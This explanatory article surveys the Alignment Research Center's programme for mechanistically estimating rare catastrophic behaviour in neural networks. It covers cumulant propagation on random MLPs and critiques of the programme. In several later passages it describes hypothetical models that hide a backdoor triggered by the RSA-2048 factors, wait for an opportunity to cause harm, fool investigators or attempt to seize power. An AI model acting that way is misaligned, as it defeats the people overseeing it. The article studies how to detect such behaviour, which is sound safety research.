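ARC's standard for success is that an estimate based on an explanation should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs. Let M(x) be the number that interests us, such as 1 if the model's output for x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Averaging M over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of M. In its first form, ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that for every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that for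 every ε:

1. G takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the structure of the network and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that the other million inputs give similar outputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 without that explanation.

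The estimator may still do some checking to work out what the explanation leaves open. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and its output is true 49 per cent of the time. It takes about 10,000 random inputs to distinguish this from 50 per cent. If only the first ten bits matter and the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking the 1,024 possible settings of those bits.

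As stated, the principle has an easy and useless solution, because π could simply contain the value of E[M(x)]. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input c, called the context, and asking for the average over x in a randomly chosen context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, each with its own answer, and an explanation no longer than the weights can't list all the answers. But the condition limits only the average error over contexts, so the estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a few. ARC argues that requiring accuracy in every context would be too demanding.

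An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so in a second version of the principle, a program builds π while the network trains, in about the same time as training takes. If the two took equally long, making a model would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The estimator doesn't check whether π is true, so its accuracy, averaged over the randomness of training, would have to follow from a theorem about the program that builds π.

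### Estimating a network without running it

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outperforms sampling on untrained networks. The task is to estimate a network's average output from its weights when the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each has n neurons per layer and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n.

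Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations at each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate those of each layer in turn, up to the output, without running the network on any input.

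A simplified version works on this tiny network, where x₁ and x₂ come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

Each inner ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The ReLUs' difference is far from a bell curve because it is 0 whenever both inputs are negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, and the sum is much closer to a bell curve, so the method starts from a better approximation.

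Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², assuming a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks. For networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, it achieved the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

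The method did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 random samples take. With that limit, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

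### What still separates this from trained networks

The advantage shrinks quickly as networks get deeper. With 2 hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with 4 by a factor of 10 to 100. With 8, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theorem implies that it would beat sampling again in a wide enough network. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because some operations that make up little of the arithmetic take most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

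In 2026, ARC held a contest, run by AIcrowd, to improve the method. AIcrowd acknowledged that ARC's algorithms break down as networks get deeper, and it let entrants use any approach, including sampling. AIcrowd's example network had 8 hidden layers, while jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes a version of the problem with 32.

Random weights are a more serious limitation than depth. A random network has no learned behaviour to explain. The method also relies on low-order cumulants capturing most of what matters, and training can change that. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Their means and covariances are the same as for three independent coin flips, but all three equal 1 a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. If a dangerous behaviour occurred only when all three equalled 1, a method that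 tracked only means and covariances would underestimate its probability by half.

ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training to identify which higher-order patterns have become important. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another by using their estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

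*AlgZoo*, a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a sense of how much work remains. The networks are trained on simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 adjustable values. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 adjustable values.

### Finding the explanations

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its programme could work. In a series of posts, he pointed out that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of its training data and, ultimately, because of American history. An explanation of the model has to take this fact as given. But an explanation that also took as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to would be useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw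 no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

He also worried that a search for explanations would pursue the wrong ones. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A program that looks for the simplest explanation of what the model has learned could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never find the facts that reveal deception.

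ARC now maintains, more boldly than before, that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about outside data need to be taken as given, preferably simple ones. An explanation can assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is simple, but it should derive the fact that a model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano (2026) adds in *Returning to ARC* that an explanation should capture all the structure a model has learned, while the estimator uses more computing time on the unstructured details. On this view, nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the model to explain.

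These answers make the aim clearer but more demanding. They also leave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with the problem that nobody can describe real data exactly. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer proposes learning about the data from samples but analysing the model itself only mechanistically. He reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, which isn't a concern with data from nature.

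Suppose a model fails when a measurement exceeds 4, and measurements follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0. A hundred samples are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and therefore the failure probability of 3 in 100,000 to within about 50 per cent, even though the samples would almost certainly contain no failures. But if one measurement in a thousand came from a faulty instrument that always reads above 4, failures would be about thirty times as common, and a hundred samples would probably not reveal the fault. The distinction between model and nature is also less clear for a language model, since some of its inputs come from people trying to make it misbehave.

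### Rare and dangerous behaviour

Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that explanations would reveal the failures ARC cares about most, even if a program could find such explanations. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 in a trillion. But the three properties may well occur together in real prompts, and that correlation depends on the people writing them rather than on the model.

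ARC's usual reply is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows", and that a model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm must have some idea of how likely that opportunity is. Matolcsi tried for a year to work out what this standard means in general, without success. He argues that if it refers to a probability the model explicitly considers while planning, the task is to find out what the model believes, and it is unclear how estimates over a whole distribution of inputs would help.

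A model could also misbehave only after a signal that almost never occurs in any test. Christiano's old example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor when Matolcsi wrote. Any distribution of test inputs that people can construct gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give an astronomically small risk, and training the model to reduce that risk would have no noticeable effect.

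ARC accepts that its method would have to cover input distributions from which nobody can draw samples. For example, "a correct factorisation of RSA-2048" specifies such a distribution exactly. An estimator that works by deduction might still be able to predict what the model would do on these inputs. According to Matolcsi, ARC had not worked out a solution.

Matolcsi also thinks that good estimates of this kind may be impossible. He asks how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least a hundred words that end in a death threat. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he can't see how anyone would add them up. When he wrote, ARC's only experimental results on language models were discouraging, because its method did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for how unusual they are. The 2026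 results on rare events are much better, but they concern random networks, in which no signal has been hidden.

### The programme in 2026

In June 2026, Winer described the plan as a pipeline in which a program would monitor a model's training, record structure as it appears, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. Monitoring the training may be necessary because analysing the finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training has to be monitored, companies that build new models by further training old ones might have to start again from scratch, a practical difficulty that Matolcsi had raised.

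Winer acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure, and wrote that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent little time on real data and even less on defining mathematically what a model should be trained to do. It had also set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, an older idea for flagging an output that looks good for an unusual reason. Winer could not explain how it would work and thought nobody else at ARC could either.

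Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, as physicists and mathematicians generally assume, and he thinks this is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network. He thinks this is more likely false than true. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining those in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

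Another reader asked what people would learn from an explanation of a chess program if they couldn't read the explanation. Christiano answered that it would not teach anyone the rules of chess, and that the word "trying" would never appear in it. But people could use it to estimate how likely the program is to win from a given position, with less computation than playing many games would take. If the program had a hidden tendency to play badly in certain positions, the estimate for those positions would be lower.

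He suggests asking a similar question about a model that might try to seize power: how likely is it that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated? The estimated probability should jump when the model begins its attempt, even though nobody has read the explanation. It wouldn't jump if the model could deceive the investigators, because the question is about what they would find. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would solve most of the problem. To catch a model that can fool any investigation, ARC would need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, and it hasn't spent much time on that recently.
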